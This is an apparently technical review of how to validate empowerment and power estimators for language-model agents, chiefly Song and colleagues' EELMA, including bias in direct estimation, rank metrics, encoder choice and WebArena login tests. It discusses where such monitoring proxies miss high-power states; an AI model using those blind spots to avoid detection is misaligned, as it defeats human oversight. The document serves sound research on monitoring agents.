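Direct estimation needs recorded runs in which the analyst can see the true state. For every visit to a state, Song and colleagues record the action and the state k steps later in the same run, drawing k at random with probability (1 − γ)γ^k. For each state, they count how often each action preceded each later state, divide by the number of times the agent took that action, and compute the mutual information from these fractions. The agent's overall score is the average of this value over all visits.

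In this procedure, the random number of steps can be zero, so at γ = 0.9 a tenth of the draws return the present state and carry no information about the action. The counts also pool all delays, whereas the formula in the paper, read literally, compares probabilities separately for each delay. Suppose one action leads to page X and then page Y, and another leads to Y and then X. Someone who knows the delay can tell from the page which action the agent took, which gives one bit of information. Pooling the delays in equal shares makes the two actions look identical, so the information is zero. EELMA doesn't receive the delay either, so the pooled version is the right reference for it.

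The result is itself an estimate, and in most cases it is too high. If an agent visits a state twice, takes different actions and ends up in different places, the counts show one bit of information, even if the action had no effect. With more visits such coincidences shrink but don't vanish. When actions have no influence and every successor is reasonably common, the average excess is roughly

(actions − 1)(successors − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits

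where N is the number of visits to the state. With 4 actions, 10 successors and 50 visits, this comes to 27/69.3, or about 0.39 bits, where the true value is zero. The mean reference values that Song and colleagues report are 0.134 bits in their grid and 0.295 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and their description of direct estimation includes no correction for this bias. Their counts per state may well be higher than 50. But without knowing them one can't say how much of the reference is control and how much is coincidence, and rarely visited states will tend to look more powerful than they are.

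The excess varies between states, and this variation affects a ranking more than the average excess does. If each action has a single certain successor and the analyst looks only one step ahead, counting instead understates the information by about (successors − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. A state visited only once always scores zero, whatever the agent could do there.

The simplest remedy is more data. Reducing the 0.39 bits to 0.01 takes about 1,950 visits to the state, and more if many of them come from the same run, since the steps that follow those visits largely overlap. This is feasible for the 81 configurations of the four-disk Tower of Hanoi, but 6.4 million arrangements of boxes would require over 12 billion visits, each with a call to a language model.

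Shuffling is a check that takes less work. The analyst takes all visits to one state, randomly reassigns the recorded actions among them and recomputes the information. This breaks any real link between action and outcome but preserves how often each occurs, so the average over many shuffles estimates the value that counting would give for an agent with no control. Subtracting that average removes most of the bias where outcomes are noisy, but overcorrects where they are nearly certain.

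Actions can also predict the future without causing it, and more data won't fix this. Salge and colleagues warn that observed data give a valid measure of influence only if nothing else affects both the action and the outcome, but an agent's goal affects both. Suppose the agent is told to finish on the orders page in half the runs on the toy website and on the settings page in the other half, and it happens to scroll first in one case and wait first in the other. Scrolling changes nothing, yet the first action predicts where the agent will end up, so the measure computed from counts assigns it up to one bit of influence. In Song and colleagues' grid, the goal is in the system prompt, while the observation at each step lists only positions, so counts based on positions alone mix runs with different goals. An estimator trained on the same runs would learn the same association and therefore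 agree with the flawed reference.

An analyst who controls the simulator can avoid this by intervening. At a chosen state, the analyst draws an action from the agent's overall action frequencies there, ignoring the current run's goal, then forces that action and lets the agent continue. Any remaining link between the action and the future must be caused by the action. If the agent has no memory, the analyst can do better by querying it many times for each combination of state and goal, then calculating the future states from the known transition table. Only the agent's choices are then estimated, so the environment adds no sampling error.

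### Choosing test environments

An environment is useful for validation if its states differ in power for several reasons, so that a proxy can't do well by tracking only one of them. Dead ends and doorways are the easiest features to include. They help distinguish measures that consider only local options from those that account for the whole layout, as the two-room example shows.

The test environments should include noise because it makes POWER and empowerment diverge. Moves in both of Song and colleagues' text games are deterministic, so the games can't be used to test how a proxy handles unreliable actions. Jung's taxi environment is a convenient alternative. The taxi's moves don't go as intended 20% of the time, and it can pick up a passenger only where one is waiting, so some cells offer an outcome that their neighbours don't.

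Movable objects give the agent control over more than its own position. Song and colleagues placed their agent behind movable boxes in one scenario and behind fixed boxes in another. The text at each step gives only the locations of the agent and the boxes, so the descriptions can be identical even though the agent has far more control in one scenario. Such pairs are a demanding test of a proxy if the analyst puts both scenarios in one dataset and the difference appears only earlier in the run, for instance when the agent first pushes a box. A proxy that scores each observation from its text alone will then give both states the same value.

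Irreversible steps matter most for the dominance order, which ranks two states if one of them can reproduce every next step available in the other. Familiar test environments contain few such pairs. The 3-by-3 grid has none. For example, an agent in a corner can stay there or move to either adjacent cell, and no other cell offers all three options. In a grid maze where the agent can stay put, each dead end normally forms one ranked pair with the cell next to it. The four-disk Tower of Hanoi has 3,240 pairs of configurations, and the order ranks only six, which pair each of the three configurations that have every disk on one rod with the two the agent can reach from it by moving the smallest disk. The toy website has only four states, but the order ranks all six of its pairs, one of them as a tie, because the agent can always log out or close the session from inside but cannot always get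 back.

Analysts can add ranked pairs by giving the agent a key that opens some doors and letting it permanently discard the key as part of any move. With the key, the agent can do everything it could do without it, so a 40-cell maze supplies 40 ranked pairs, one per cell. A shutdown action available everywhere also adds a pair for every state, but these pairs all include the same shut-down state, so a proxy could rank them all correctly just by scoring that state lowest. These pairs test proxies for POWER and empowerment, but not for effective empowerment, which need not follow the same ranking.

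## Comparing an estimator with exact values

The analyst runs the estimator on states whose exact values are known and compares the estimates with those values. One summary figure isn't enough, because an estimator can rank the states almost correctly and still give the wrong amount of power for each one. It can also be accurate on average but far off for the most powerful state.

### What to report

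Suppose an environment has five states, ranked here from least to most powerful.

| State | Exact (bits) | Estimated (bits) | Error | Exact rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| R | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 3 | 3 |
| S | 1.0 | 1.1 | +0.1 | 4 | 5 |
| T | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 5 | 4 |

The bias is the average error, here −0.16 bits. Positive and negative errors cancel in the bias, so analysts also report the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which is 0.49 bits in this example. The squared RMSE equals the squared bias plus the variance of the errors, or 0.24 = 0.03 + 0.21. Most of the squared error therefore comes from variation between states, and adding 0.16 bits to every estimate would only reduce the RMSE to about 0.46 bits.

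An RMSE is hard to interpret without knowing how much the exact values vary. An estimator that gave all five states the correct mean, 0.86 bits, would have an RMSE of 0.66 bits, which is the standard deviation of the exact values. The estimator in the table has an RMSE only slightly lower than that.

Spearman's coefficient measures rank agreement using the difference d between each state's two ranks. With n states and no ties,

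Spearman = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Four of the five states are one rank out, so Σd² is 4 and the coefficient is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's coefficient counts pairs of states instead:

Kendall = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The estimator reverses two of the ten pairs (P and Q, S and T) and orders the other eight correctly, so Kendall's coefficient is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Kendall's coefficient is easier to interpret than Spearman's, since 0.6 means that the estimator orders 80% of pairs correctly. It is also usually smaller, so a Spearman coefficient of 0.8 in one paper and a Kendall coefficient of 0.6 in another may describe equally good estimators.

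Neither coefficient means much with only five states. Eight of the 120 possible orderings have a Spearman coefficient of at least 0.8, so a random ordering scores that high about 7% of the time.

Ties cause a different problem. On the 3-by-3 grid, one-step empowerment has one value for corners, one for edges and one for the centre. Suppose an estimator ranks every corner below every edge and every edge below the centre, but adds a little noise to each cell. The usual version of Kendall's coefficient for tied data is then only 0.82, because the noise gives different estimates to cells whose exact values are tied. It therefore helps to also report the share of pairs with different exact values that the estimator puts in the right order, which here is 100%.

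For monitoring, the error at T matters most. A program that raises an alarm at 1.05 bits would flag S and miss T, which has twice the power. A rank coefficient can be high despite this kind of error. If the estimate for T were 1.2 bits, Spearman's coefficient would rise to 0.9 and T would rank first, but the estimate would still be 0.8 bits too low. A report should therefore give the error for, say, the top tenth of states by exact value, and say how many of those states are also in the estimator's top tenth. The slope of a straight line fitted to the estimates against the exact values is also useful. In the table it is 0.42, so when two states differ by one bit in exact power, their estimates differ on average by less than half a bit.

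Finally, a report should specify whether it weights states equally or by how often the agent visits them. The two weightings can give very different results, as the Tower of Hanoi figures below may illustrate.

### Earlier estimators and their yardsticks

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) estimated empowerment by training a neural network to guess an agent's actions from where it started and where it ended up. The better the guesses, the more information the actions carried. The agent that goes left or right with equal probability and ends up on the wrong side 10% of the time has an empowerment of 0.531 bits. A network that assigns 90% probability to the likelier action recovers this value exactly, while one that assigns it 70% gives an estimate of 0.363 bits.

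Apart from sampling noise, a bad guesser can only make this figure too low. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Soelch and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for the shortfall, which is the average divergence between the actions' true and guessed probabilities. In the example it is 0.168 bits. Computing the shortfall requires the true probabilities, so the formula can't replace a comparison with exact values. Mohamed and Rezende also take their final number from another network fitted to the first one's output, and this number isn't guaranteed to stay below the exact value.

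They compared it with exact values from the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm in rooms and mazes of at most 400 states, looking five steps ahead. The algorithm had the full list of states, while their networks saw only 20-by-20-pixel images. For three layouts they compared maps of empowerment by eye, and the peaks fell in the same places. For one, a pair of connected rooms, they plotted estimates against exact values and fitted a line:

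estimate = −0.083 + 1 × exact value (in nats; one nat is 1.44 bits)

This is a good result because a slope of 1 means the estimator doesn't compress differences between states, and the offset is a constant bias of about −0.12 bits. The paper's text reports a correlation of 1.00 and an R² of 0.90. For a fitted line, R² is the square of the correlation, so the correlation should be about 0.95, and the reported 1.00 appears to be the slope.

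Mohamed and Rezende argue that the location of the maximum is what matters for choosing actions. That is reasonable for an agent that heads for the most empowered state nearby, but a monitor also needs accurate values elsewhere. Karl and colleagues relied more on behaviour as evidence. They trained agents to maximise their estimate and saw a pendulum swing itself upright and a ball move to the middle of its box, as earlier work on empowerment predicted, but any other score that peaked in the same places would also have passed this test.

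In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to represent states and actions so that the future state is a matrix multiplied by the actions, plus Gaussian noise. Empowerment can then be computed from the matrix with a short calculation. For the pendulum, they compared their estimates with an analytical solution, which is itself an approximation because it covers three time steps and treats the effect of the actions as linear.

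They also rescaled the maps before comparing them by eye, which hides any error in bias or scale. This could miss a discrepancy like the one in their printed formula, which uses the singular values of the matrix (the factors by which it stretches its inputs) where the standard formula for a Gaussian channel uses their squares. If both the estimate and the reference were computed this way, no comparison between them would reveal the discrepancy.

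Zhao and colleagues also ran the 2015 estimator. It produced the correct map in the ball-in-a-box environment, but with images of the pendulum it failed to give the upright position a high value. They were a rival team testing an older method, and they may not have tuned their version as well as the original. Still, the estimator had closely matched exact values in the two rooms, and its map was qualitatively wrong for the pendulum, which has only two state variables.

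### How EELMA's estimate works

EELMA adapts a method from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024), which estimated the effective empowerment of a person whom a robot was assisting. Song et al. (ICML 2026) applied the method to agents that read and write text.

A text encoder, a pretrained network that turns text into numbers, and a small trainable layer convert each observation and action into 32 numbers. Two further networks, φ and ψ, process the present and the future respectively. Multiplying their outputs entry by entry and adding up gives a score for how well a future s* fits the present:

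f(s, a, s*) = φ(s, a) · ψ(s*), with the action visible

g(s, s*) = φ(s) · ψ(s*), with the action hidden

Training uses batches of 256 moments from recorded runs. For each moment, the networks have to give the future that actually followed a higher score than the other futures in the batch. The loss for moment i with the action visible is

−log [exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, s*ᵢ) / average over j of exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, s*ⱼ)]

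and the loss with the action hidden has the same form. If training succeeds, f approaches log [P(s*|s, a) / P(s*)] and g approaches log [P(s*|s) / P(s*)], each up to an added term. When EELMA subtracts g from f, the overall frequency P(s*) drops out:

f − g = log [P(s*|s, a) / P(s*|s)] + leftover

Effective empowerment is the average of the logarithm over observed actions and futures. For the agent that slips 10% of the time, each side has probability 0.5 when the action is hidden. When the action is visible, the intended side has probability 0.9 and the other side 0.1. The logarithm is therefore log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits when the move succeeds and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits when it fails. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits, as before.

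The leftover could change how states rank. Song and colleagues treat it as the difference between two constants and acknowledge that it leaves some bias. A constant would shift every state's score equally and so preserve the ranking. But their loss, as written, compares each moment with many futures and never each future with many moments. Adding the same amount to all of one moment's scores doesn't change that loss, so training doesn't determine the amount, and it can differ between states. Myers and colleagues remove this freedom with a loss that compares in both directions. Another remedy is to subtract the logarithm of the average in the denominator above from each score, which cancels any amount that all of a moment's scores share.

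The estimate can also be either too high or too low, although an appendix describes it as a lower bound on the true information. Each of the two training objectives gives a lower bound on a quantity of information, but the difference between two lower bounds can be above or below the true difference. In Song and colleagues' averages, EELMA is 11% above the reference in their grid and 24% below it in the Tower of Hanoi.

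### The tests in two text games

In the grid, GPT-4o-mini starts in the top-left corner with instructions to reach a random goal. Song and colleagues either enclosed it with fixed boxes, enclosed it with movable ones, or placed fixed boxes that left a way out. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rearranges four disks from one random configuration to another. The researchers collected 800 runs, trained EELMA on them and computed the reference values by direct estimation.

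EELMA's average estimate settled near the reference within about 10,000 training steps. Song and colleagues also report strong correlations between EELMA and direct estimation for individual states. The pattern makes sense, since empowerment was lowest when the agent was enclosed, higher when it had a way out, and highest when there were movable boxes. Empowerment was also higher when the disks were spread over several rods than when they were all on one.

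These correlations are stronger evidence if they cover many distinct states. When fixed boxes enclose the agent, it can only move back and forth between two squares, which leaves almost nothing to rank. For the Tower of Hanoi, the paper displays configurations after merging those that differ only in which rod is which, reducing 81 configurations to 14. If the correlation also covers only those 14 groups, even a coefficient of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.93. Pooling the grid scenarios would give more points, but much of the agreement could then come from the estimator distinguishing trapped agents from free ones. Reporting the coefficient and number of states for each scenario would let readers judge how strong the evidence is.

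Song and colleagues also scored individual actions. Legal moves scored significantly higher than moves that fail, such as walking into a box, and the paper presents this as evidence that EELMA identifies influential actions. But the exact scores needn't follow that pattern. If an agent makes one legal move 90% of the time and walks into a box the other 10%, the failed move's exact score one step ahead is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits, because staying put is the rarer outcome. The legal move scores only 0.15 bits. The effect is weaker when looking further ahead, since a failed move often only delays the agent by a step. The right check is to compare each action's score with its exact value. The main error table covers only states, although the login example depends on action scores.

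### How large the errors are

In both games, Song and colleagues ran both methods on the original observations and on a language model's paraphrases of them. All values below are in bits, and the errors are RMSEs relative to direct estimation on the original text.

| Method | Grid, mean | Grid, error | Hanoi, mean | Hanoi, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimation, fixed format | 0.134 | (reference) | 0.295 | (reference) |
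| EELMA, fixed format | 0.149 | 0.056 | 0.223 | 0.158 |
| Direct estimation, paraphrased | 0.011 | 0.302 | 0.082 | 0.438 |
| EELMA, paraphrased | 0.155 | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0.127 |

EELMA's error of 0.056 bits in the grid is 42% of the average value. If errors at different states are independent, the error in the difference between two states is √2 times as large, or 0.08 bits. Two states would then have to differ by about 0.16 bits, more than the average value itself, for us to be confident of their order.

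EELMA's error looks smaller when compared with the spread of the exact values. Direct estimation on paraphrased text returns almost zero on average, so its error of 0.302 bits is probably close to that of an estimator that always returns zero. If so, the reference values in the grid have a standard deviation of about 0.27 bits, nearly five times EELMA's error. Most states would then have little empowerment and a few would have a lot. EELMA could separate these two groups well while ordering the low-empowerment states almost at random. That would be useful for finding pivotal moments if the errors are no larger for high-empowerment states than for the rest, but this can't be checked from an overall RMSE.

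The figures for paraphrased Hanoi are inconsistent. An RMSE can't be smaller than the absolute value of the mean error over the same states with the same weights. The means differ by 0.295 − 0.025 = 0.270 bits, but the reported RMSE is 0.127. The other five comparisons in the table pass this test.

The paper's text is also inconsistent about paraphrasing. Its main section cites the error table as evidence that EELMA is robust to paraphrasing in both games, and in that table the Hanoi error falls from 0.158 to 0.127 with paraphrasing. But an appendix, based on the means, reports that performance on Hanoi "degrades substantially".

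The figures may come from different training runs, or one may be a mistake. Both could also be right if the error counts every state equally while the means count every visit. In that case, at most 22% of states can have errors of 0.27 bits or more, because a larger share would push the RMSE above 0.127. The agent would have to spend much of its time in those states for the averages to differ as they do, so EELMA would be least accurate in the states the agent visits most. Until someone resolves this, the evidence for robustness to paraphrasing comes from the grid alone.

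The reference uses direct estimation, which tends to overstate information when counts are low, so an estimator without this bias would wrongly appear to underestimate it. The reference and EELMA also use the same runs, so they can agree only because both reflect the same chance link between action and outcome.

To help detect this, the analyst can split the runs, compute reference values from one half and train EELMA on the other, so that the two no longer share sampling noise. Comparing the counts from the two halves also shows how noisy the reference is. If they correlate at 0.7, the standard Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 2 × 0.7/1.7, or 0.82, for the full set of counts. We would then expect even a perfect estimator to correlate with the full reference at only √0.82, or 0.91. An estimator that does clearly better than this has probably learned some of the reference's noise.

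### Text encoders and a prompted language model

Song and colleagues also tried three text encoders on the paraphrased grid. MiniLM, the smallest at 22 million parameters, had the lowest error, at 0.034 bits. E5-Small, with 33 million parameters, had an error of 0.054 bits, and E5-Base, with 110 million, had 0.045.

These differences are hard to interpret without repeated runs. E5-Small had an error of 0.056 in a second experiment with the same training method, and the main table lists 0.048 for paraphrased grid text with what seems to be the same encoder. That range is almost as wide as the gap between E5-Small and E5-Base. MiniLM's lead is larger and more likely to be real.

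The second experiment varied how much of the encoder to train. Leaving it unchanged gave an error of 0.107 bits. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed, gave 0.056. Training collapsed when it included the last two layers or the whole encoder. A collapse is easy to notice, but with an unchanged encoder, training runs normally and produces plausible numbers with nearly twice the error of LoRA. That difference was visible only by comparison with reference values, which a large environment would lack, so there would be no equivalent way to choose an encoder there.

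Song and colleagues also compared EELMA with a simpler alternative, asking a language model to score empowerment. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a definition of empowerment and a summary of each state, including the number of visits, how many different actions the agent had tried and how many different states had followed. Gemini's scores were 10 to 25 times the reference values, whereas EELMA's were within 28% of them. The researchers conclude that language models can explain empowerment but can't calculate it.

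The comparison was unfair to the language model. The prompt specified a score from 0 to 10, not a value in bits, and gave 3.25, 4.80 and 6.15 as examples of good answers. A single choice among the grid's 20 possible commands can't carry more than log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, so two of the three examples are impossible as values of effective empowerment. The prompt also defined empowerment as the maximum over all policies, which is a different quantity from effective empowerment. These instructions made an overestimate almost inevitable. Rank agreement would be a better test of whether the model can distinguish states with more control from states with less, because it ignores units. Ideally, the prompt would also define the right quantity.

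### From a 25-square grid to a website

In both games, EELMA recovered large differences in control from text alone. In the grid, it continued to do so when the wording changed and counting stopped working. The games used short, regular descriptions of a few dozen situations, and if a method failed on those, there would be little reason to expect it to work on web pages. These results support using EELMA on a website to pick out moments that deserve a closer look.

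The comparison with exact values doesn't support reading a web page's score as a number of bits, or trusting the order of two pages with similar scores. Song and colleagues tested a slightly different estimator in the games. For web pages they used a much larger text encoder, with about 7 billion parameters, and deeper networks on top of it. The grid experiments show that the choice of encoder and training method can double or triple the error, so the figure of 0.056 bits doesn't apply to the web-page estimator.

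The task also changes on the web in ways that the games can't test. An observation in the grid gives the position of everything in it, while a web page omits much of what determines the future, such as the contents of a database, and includes a lot that is irrelevant. Moves in the games are deterministic, but websites can time out or respond differently to the same click.

The contrastive method may have a further problem with websites. The wrong futures in each batch come from other runs, which often concern other tasks. If the agent is looking at sales figures and most of the wrong futures are pages about customer reviews, the networks can pick out the right future from the present page alone. Knowing the action then adds little to their accuracy, so training does little to teach them what the action does.

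An artificial website would close part of this gap. The analyst writes a transition table for a few hundred pages, has a language model generate long and varied text for each page, and lets the agent browse. The analyst can compute exact values from the table, while the agent's observations look like real web pages. The analyst can then change one thing at a time, such as page length, the number of runs per page, the rate of server errors or the amount of hidden information, and record how the estimator's error changes. The analyst should use the same encoder, networks and amount of training as on the real website, and fix them before looking at the exact values.

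## Checking a proxy where exact values cannot be computed

Nobody has the full transition table for a real website, so nobody can compute how far a score is from the exact value. An analyst can still check whether other estimators agree with the proxy, whether the score changes when an agent clearly gains or loses power, and whether it correlates with outcomes that power should help produce. A proxy can pass any of these checks for reasons unrelated to power, so how informative they are depends on how the analyst sets them up.

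### Training the same estimator again

EELMA's networks start from random weights, so training it twice on the same runs gives different scores. Song and colleagues trained it with three random seeds for each of three models on WebArena, a benchmark that sets agents tasks on sandboxed websites. The sites are a shop, the shop's administration pages, a copy of Reddit and the code-hosting service GitLab. These are Song and colleagues' average scores for the administration pages, in bits:

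| Model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.446 | 0.455 |
| o3 | 0.421 | 0.336 | 0.328 | 0.362 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.371 | 0.356 |

GPT-4o ranks first with every seed, on this site and the other three. Here, o3 scores higher than GPT-4o-mini with the first seed but lower with the other two. o3's mean is 0.006 bits higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.03 bits, so these scores give no reason to rank either model above the other.

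Scores from any two seeds correlate at 0.94 to 0.98 across the twelve averages (three models on four sites). EELMA can therefore detect the large differences among the twelve but can't order two similar models on one site. Reliability depends on how much the things being compared differ, so analysts should measure it on the comparisons they intend to make. A monitor compares single pages and actions, but Song and colleagues report repeated seeds only for site averages, in which much of the noise in single scores cancels out.

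In eleven of the seed table's twelve rows, the values never rise from the first seed to the third, which would almost never happen by chance. Each seed may shift all the scores together, in which case models should be compared within a seed. Or someone may have sorted most of the rows, in which case the correlations between seeds are too high.

Retraining with different seeds also reuses the same recorded runs, so an unusual set of runs would affect every result in the same way. To account for variation between sets of runs, the analyst can retrain EELMA on random resamples of the tasks or, better, collect a second set of runs. Training takes about four hours on a single graphics processor, so repeating it ten times is feasible.

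### Changing the encoder or the method

Scoring the same pages with a second text encoder shows whether the scores depend on which network turns the pages into numbers. In the grid, the choice of encoder changed EELMA's error noticeably, but Song and colleagues used only one encoder on WebArena. Anyone repeating the WebArena experiment with a second encoder should compare how the two versions rank both individual pages and site averages.

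Changing the whole estimation method is a more severe test. Non-parametric estimators work out mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points. Variational estimators, which include EELMA, train a network to optimise a bound on it. Generative estimators first model the data's distribution and then calculate mutual information from that model. Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, built test distributions whose mutual information is known exactly and used them to advise on which estimator suits which problem. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared all three families and found that each did best under some conditions. If two of them disagree about a website, the analyst therefore can't assume that the one with the better reputation is right.

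Estimators can also agree on a wrong value. *On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles* (2023) includes a benchmark of six estimators, four of them variational. In one test on 25-dimensional normally distributed data, the true mutual information was 1.29. Four of the six estimators gave average values of 1.05, 1.06, 1.09 and 1.16, while the other two gave 1.35 and 0.18. Trusting the majority would have given an estimate about 15% too low. Fresh data would not have revealed the error, because the estimator that averaged 1.05 had a standard deviation of only 0.02 across ten separate datasets. With 50 dimensions, the same four gave values between 1.20 and 1.45, and the true value was 1.62.

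Shared errors are most harmful when they vary from state to state, because they can then change how the states are ranked. Suppose two estimators each return the true power plus a shared error plus their own noise, and these three parts are uncorrelated, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.5. The estimators correlate with each other at 2/2.5 = 0.8, but each correlates with true power at only 1/√2.5 ≈ 0.63. If their errors had been independent, a correlation of 0.8 between the estimators would have implied that each correlated with true power at √0.8 ≈ 0.89.

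Estimators that learn from the same runs share errors. For example, an agent's goal can create a misleading link between its actions and outcomes, which all of these estimators may learn. Estimators that use the same encoder also share errors. If the encoder gives nearly the same numbers to a page whether or not the user is logged in, every method built on it will miss that difference.

The most informative second estimator is therefore one that has little in common with the first, even if it is crude. On the administration site, the analyst could take the page type and login status from the server's records, treat each combination as a state, and count transitions as in direct estimation. This loses detail, and merging different future pages can only hide information about the action. But it doesn't use the encoder, so if a page type scores high on both measures, a quirk of the text is less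 likely to be the reason.

### How noise limits a correlation

Two measures of the same thing can correlate weakly just because both are noisy. Reliability, expressed as a number, is the share of a measure's variance that would repeat if someone measured again. Independent noise adds to the variance of each measure but not to their covariance, which gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

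Two measures with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at no more than √(0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.69, even if they track the same quantity. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then correspond to a correlation of 0.5/0.69, or about 0.72, between the underlying quantities.

That correction is easy to misuse. If the second reliability is really 0.4, the corrected figure rises from 0.72 to 0.88, and reliability estimates from small samples can easily be off by that much. The formula also assumes that the two measures' errors are unrelated. Shared errors, or chance in a small sample, can push the observed correlation above the ceiling. It is safer to report the raw correlation and both reliabilities next to the corrected value.

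The reliability estimate should account for every source of noise that affects the comparison. On WebArena, most of the noise comes from the rewards, because the agents rarely succeed. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, completed only 5 of 106 tasks on the Reddit site. If we treat the tasks as a sample from a larger pool, a rough calculation from the published success counts suggests that at least a third of the variation among the twelve average rewards is sampling noise. The reliability of these averages is then at most about 0.67, so even a noiseless proxy that perfectly tracked the true average reward would be expected to correlate with the measured averages at no more than 0.82.

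### Events that should change power

Sometimes we know whether an agent's power has risen or fallen without knowing how much power it has. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An agent in a small grid starts at the bottom of a hallway and can pick up a key at the top, which lets it enter areas that are otherwise closed. It can also put the key down again, so picking it up takes away no options. A policy trained to seek high empowerment fetches the key and then goes to the middle of the room. In a larger environment where exact values can't be computed, an analyst can still check that the proxy rises after such an event.

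Song and colleagues' login experiment is a test of this type. They removed the automatic login from WebArena's shop administration site, so the agent had to find the username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with memory of one previous step logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Without memory it failed in all 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182. The researchers then compared EELMA's scores for GPT-4o's valid and invalid entries. The table gives the mean score in bits, with the number of entries in brackets.

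| What the agent typed | Valid | Invalid | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 (458) | 0.170 (22) | 0.32 |
| Password | 0.210 (244) | −0.152 (265) | below 0.001 |
| Both combined | 0.365 (702) | −0.127 (287) | below 0.001 |

The password result is the best evidence that EELMA responds to real changes in control on a website, because a valid password opens the site. The gap between valid and invalid entries is 0.36 bits for passwords and 0.28 bits for usernames. Combining the two exaggerates the gap to 0.49 bits, because usernames score higher than passwords whether or not they are valid, and they make up 65% of the valid entries but only 8% of the invalid ones.

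The username difference isn't statistically significant, but with only 22 invalid entries, significance was unlikely. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.85 bits, which includes both no effect and an effect twice as large as the one for passwords. Valid usernames scored more than twice as high as valid passwords, the opposite of what we would expect if, as Song and colleagues suggest, a username matters less because it achieves nothing without the right password. EELMA looks several steps ahead, so a valid username's score may include the effect of the login that usually follows.

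For a monitor, the overlap between individual scores matters more than the difference between averages. The username p-value implies that individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1.2 bits. If password scores vary that much, a randomly chosen valid password scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one only about six times in ten. Reporting that fraction would be more useful to the designer of a monitor than reporting a p-value. The significance tests also treat the 989 entries as independent, although the entries come from at most 182 runs and an agent that gets a password wrong may well try again. Resampling whole runs would give a more realistic margin of error.

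The experiment also can't separate power from progress on the task, because the tasks required a login. A score that measured only how close the agent was to finishing would have jumped at the same moment. Three further events would separate the two:

| Event | Access | Progress on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in when the task requires it | Rises | Rises |
| Logging in when public pages are enough | Rises | Unchanged |
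| Finding the figure the task asks for | Unchanged | Rises |
| Logging in to an account with no extra rights | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A power proxy should rise after the first two events and stay level after the others. The last event is a useful control because the agent types similar input and sees a similar confirmation. The analyst can also reverse the test by letting the session expire or withdrawing the agent's rights halfway through a run.

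Whether a proxy should rise or fall after an event depends on the quantity it is meant to estimate. An agent's POWER or empowerment shouldn't fall when it gains a login that it can give up again. Its effective empowerment could fall, though, if it tried various things while locked out and then went straight to one report every time it got in. The analyst should write down the expected change for each event before looking at the scores.

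### Outcomes in games and simulated robots

If a proxy works, an agent that seeks out high-scoring states should end up in places where it can do a lot. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in environments too large for exact calculation. Its method learns a set of distinct behaviours, or skills, and scores a state by how easily a network can tell from later states which skill the agent was using. A second policy learns to seek high-scoring states. The researchers warn that a high information score doesn't guarantee meaningful behaviour. One version of their estimator reached high values for a simulated ant because the networks had overfitted to tiny changes in the ant's position.

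They therefore tracked outcomes that weren't part of the training. In Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of 22 achievements per game without being rewarded for any of them, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method of this kind. They also measured the ant's distance from the centre of its arena or from a ball, and a robot gripper's distance from some blocks. Their agents moved to the expected places. Agents trained with Mohamed and Rezende's estimator or with Zhao and colleagues' did so less consistently or hardly moved at all. However, the inventors of the new method were again the ones who ran the older methods.

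The expected outcome depends on which variables the analyst includes in the future state. The ant went to the ball when the researchers defined empowerment over the ball's position alone, but it went to the middle of the arena when they included all 42 variables that describe the ant and the ball. Both results are sensible, but someone who had predicted the wrong one for the chosen definition would have blamed the estimator.

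In Crafter, estimated empowerment and the number of achievements both rose during training. This is weak evidence, since almost anything that improves with training would also rise. A comparison with an agent rewarded only for staying alive is more informative. That agent learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting, so the empowerment score captured something beyond survival.

### Task reward, and what the points are

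Song and colleagues mainly measure performance by discounted reward, which is higher when an agent completes more tasks and completes them in fewer steps. On three of the four WebArena sites, they report strong correlations (0.83 to 0.94) between this reward and EELMA's score. Each point in these correlations is one model's average over an entire site, and the published tables give three models per site, which affects how strong this evidence is.

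The paper labels the coefficients Rs, which usually means Spearman's rank correlation, but they can't be Spearman coefficients. With three untied points, Spearman's coefficient can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. With four, it can only be a multiple of 0.2, so it could not be 0.83 or 0.94. Pearson correlations calculated from the three models in the tables match the reported range exactly.

| Site | Pearson, discounted reward | Spearman, discounted reward | Pearson, success rate |
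|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| Reddit | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Shop administration | 0.83 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Shop | −0.11 | −0.5 | not calculated |

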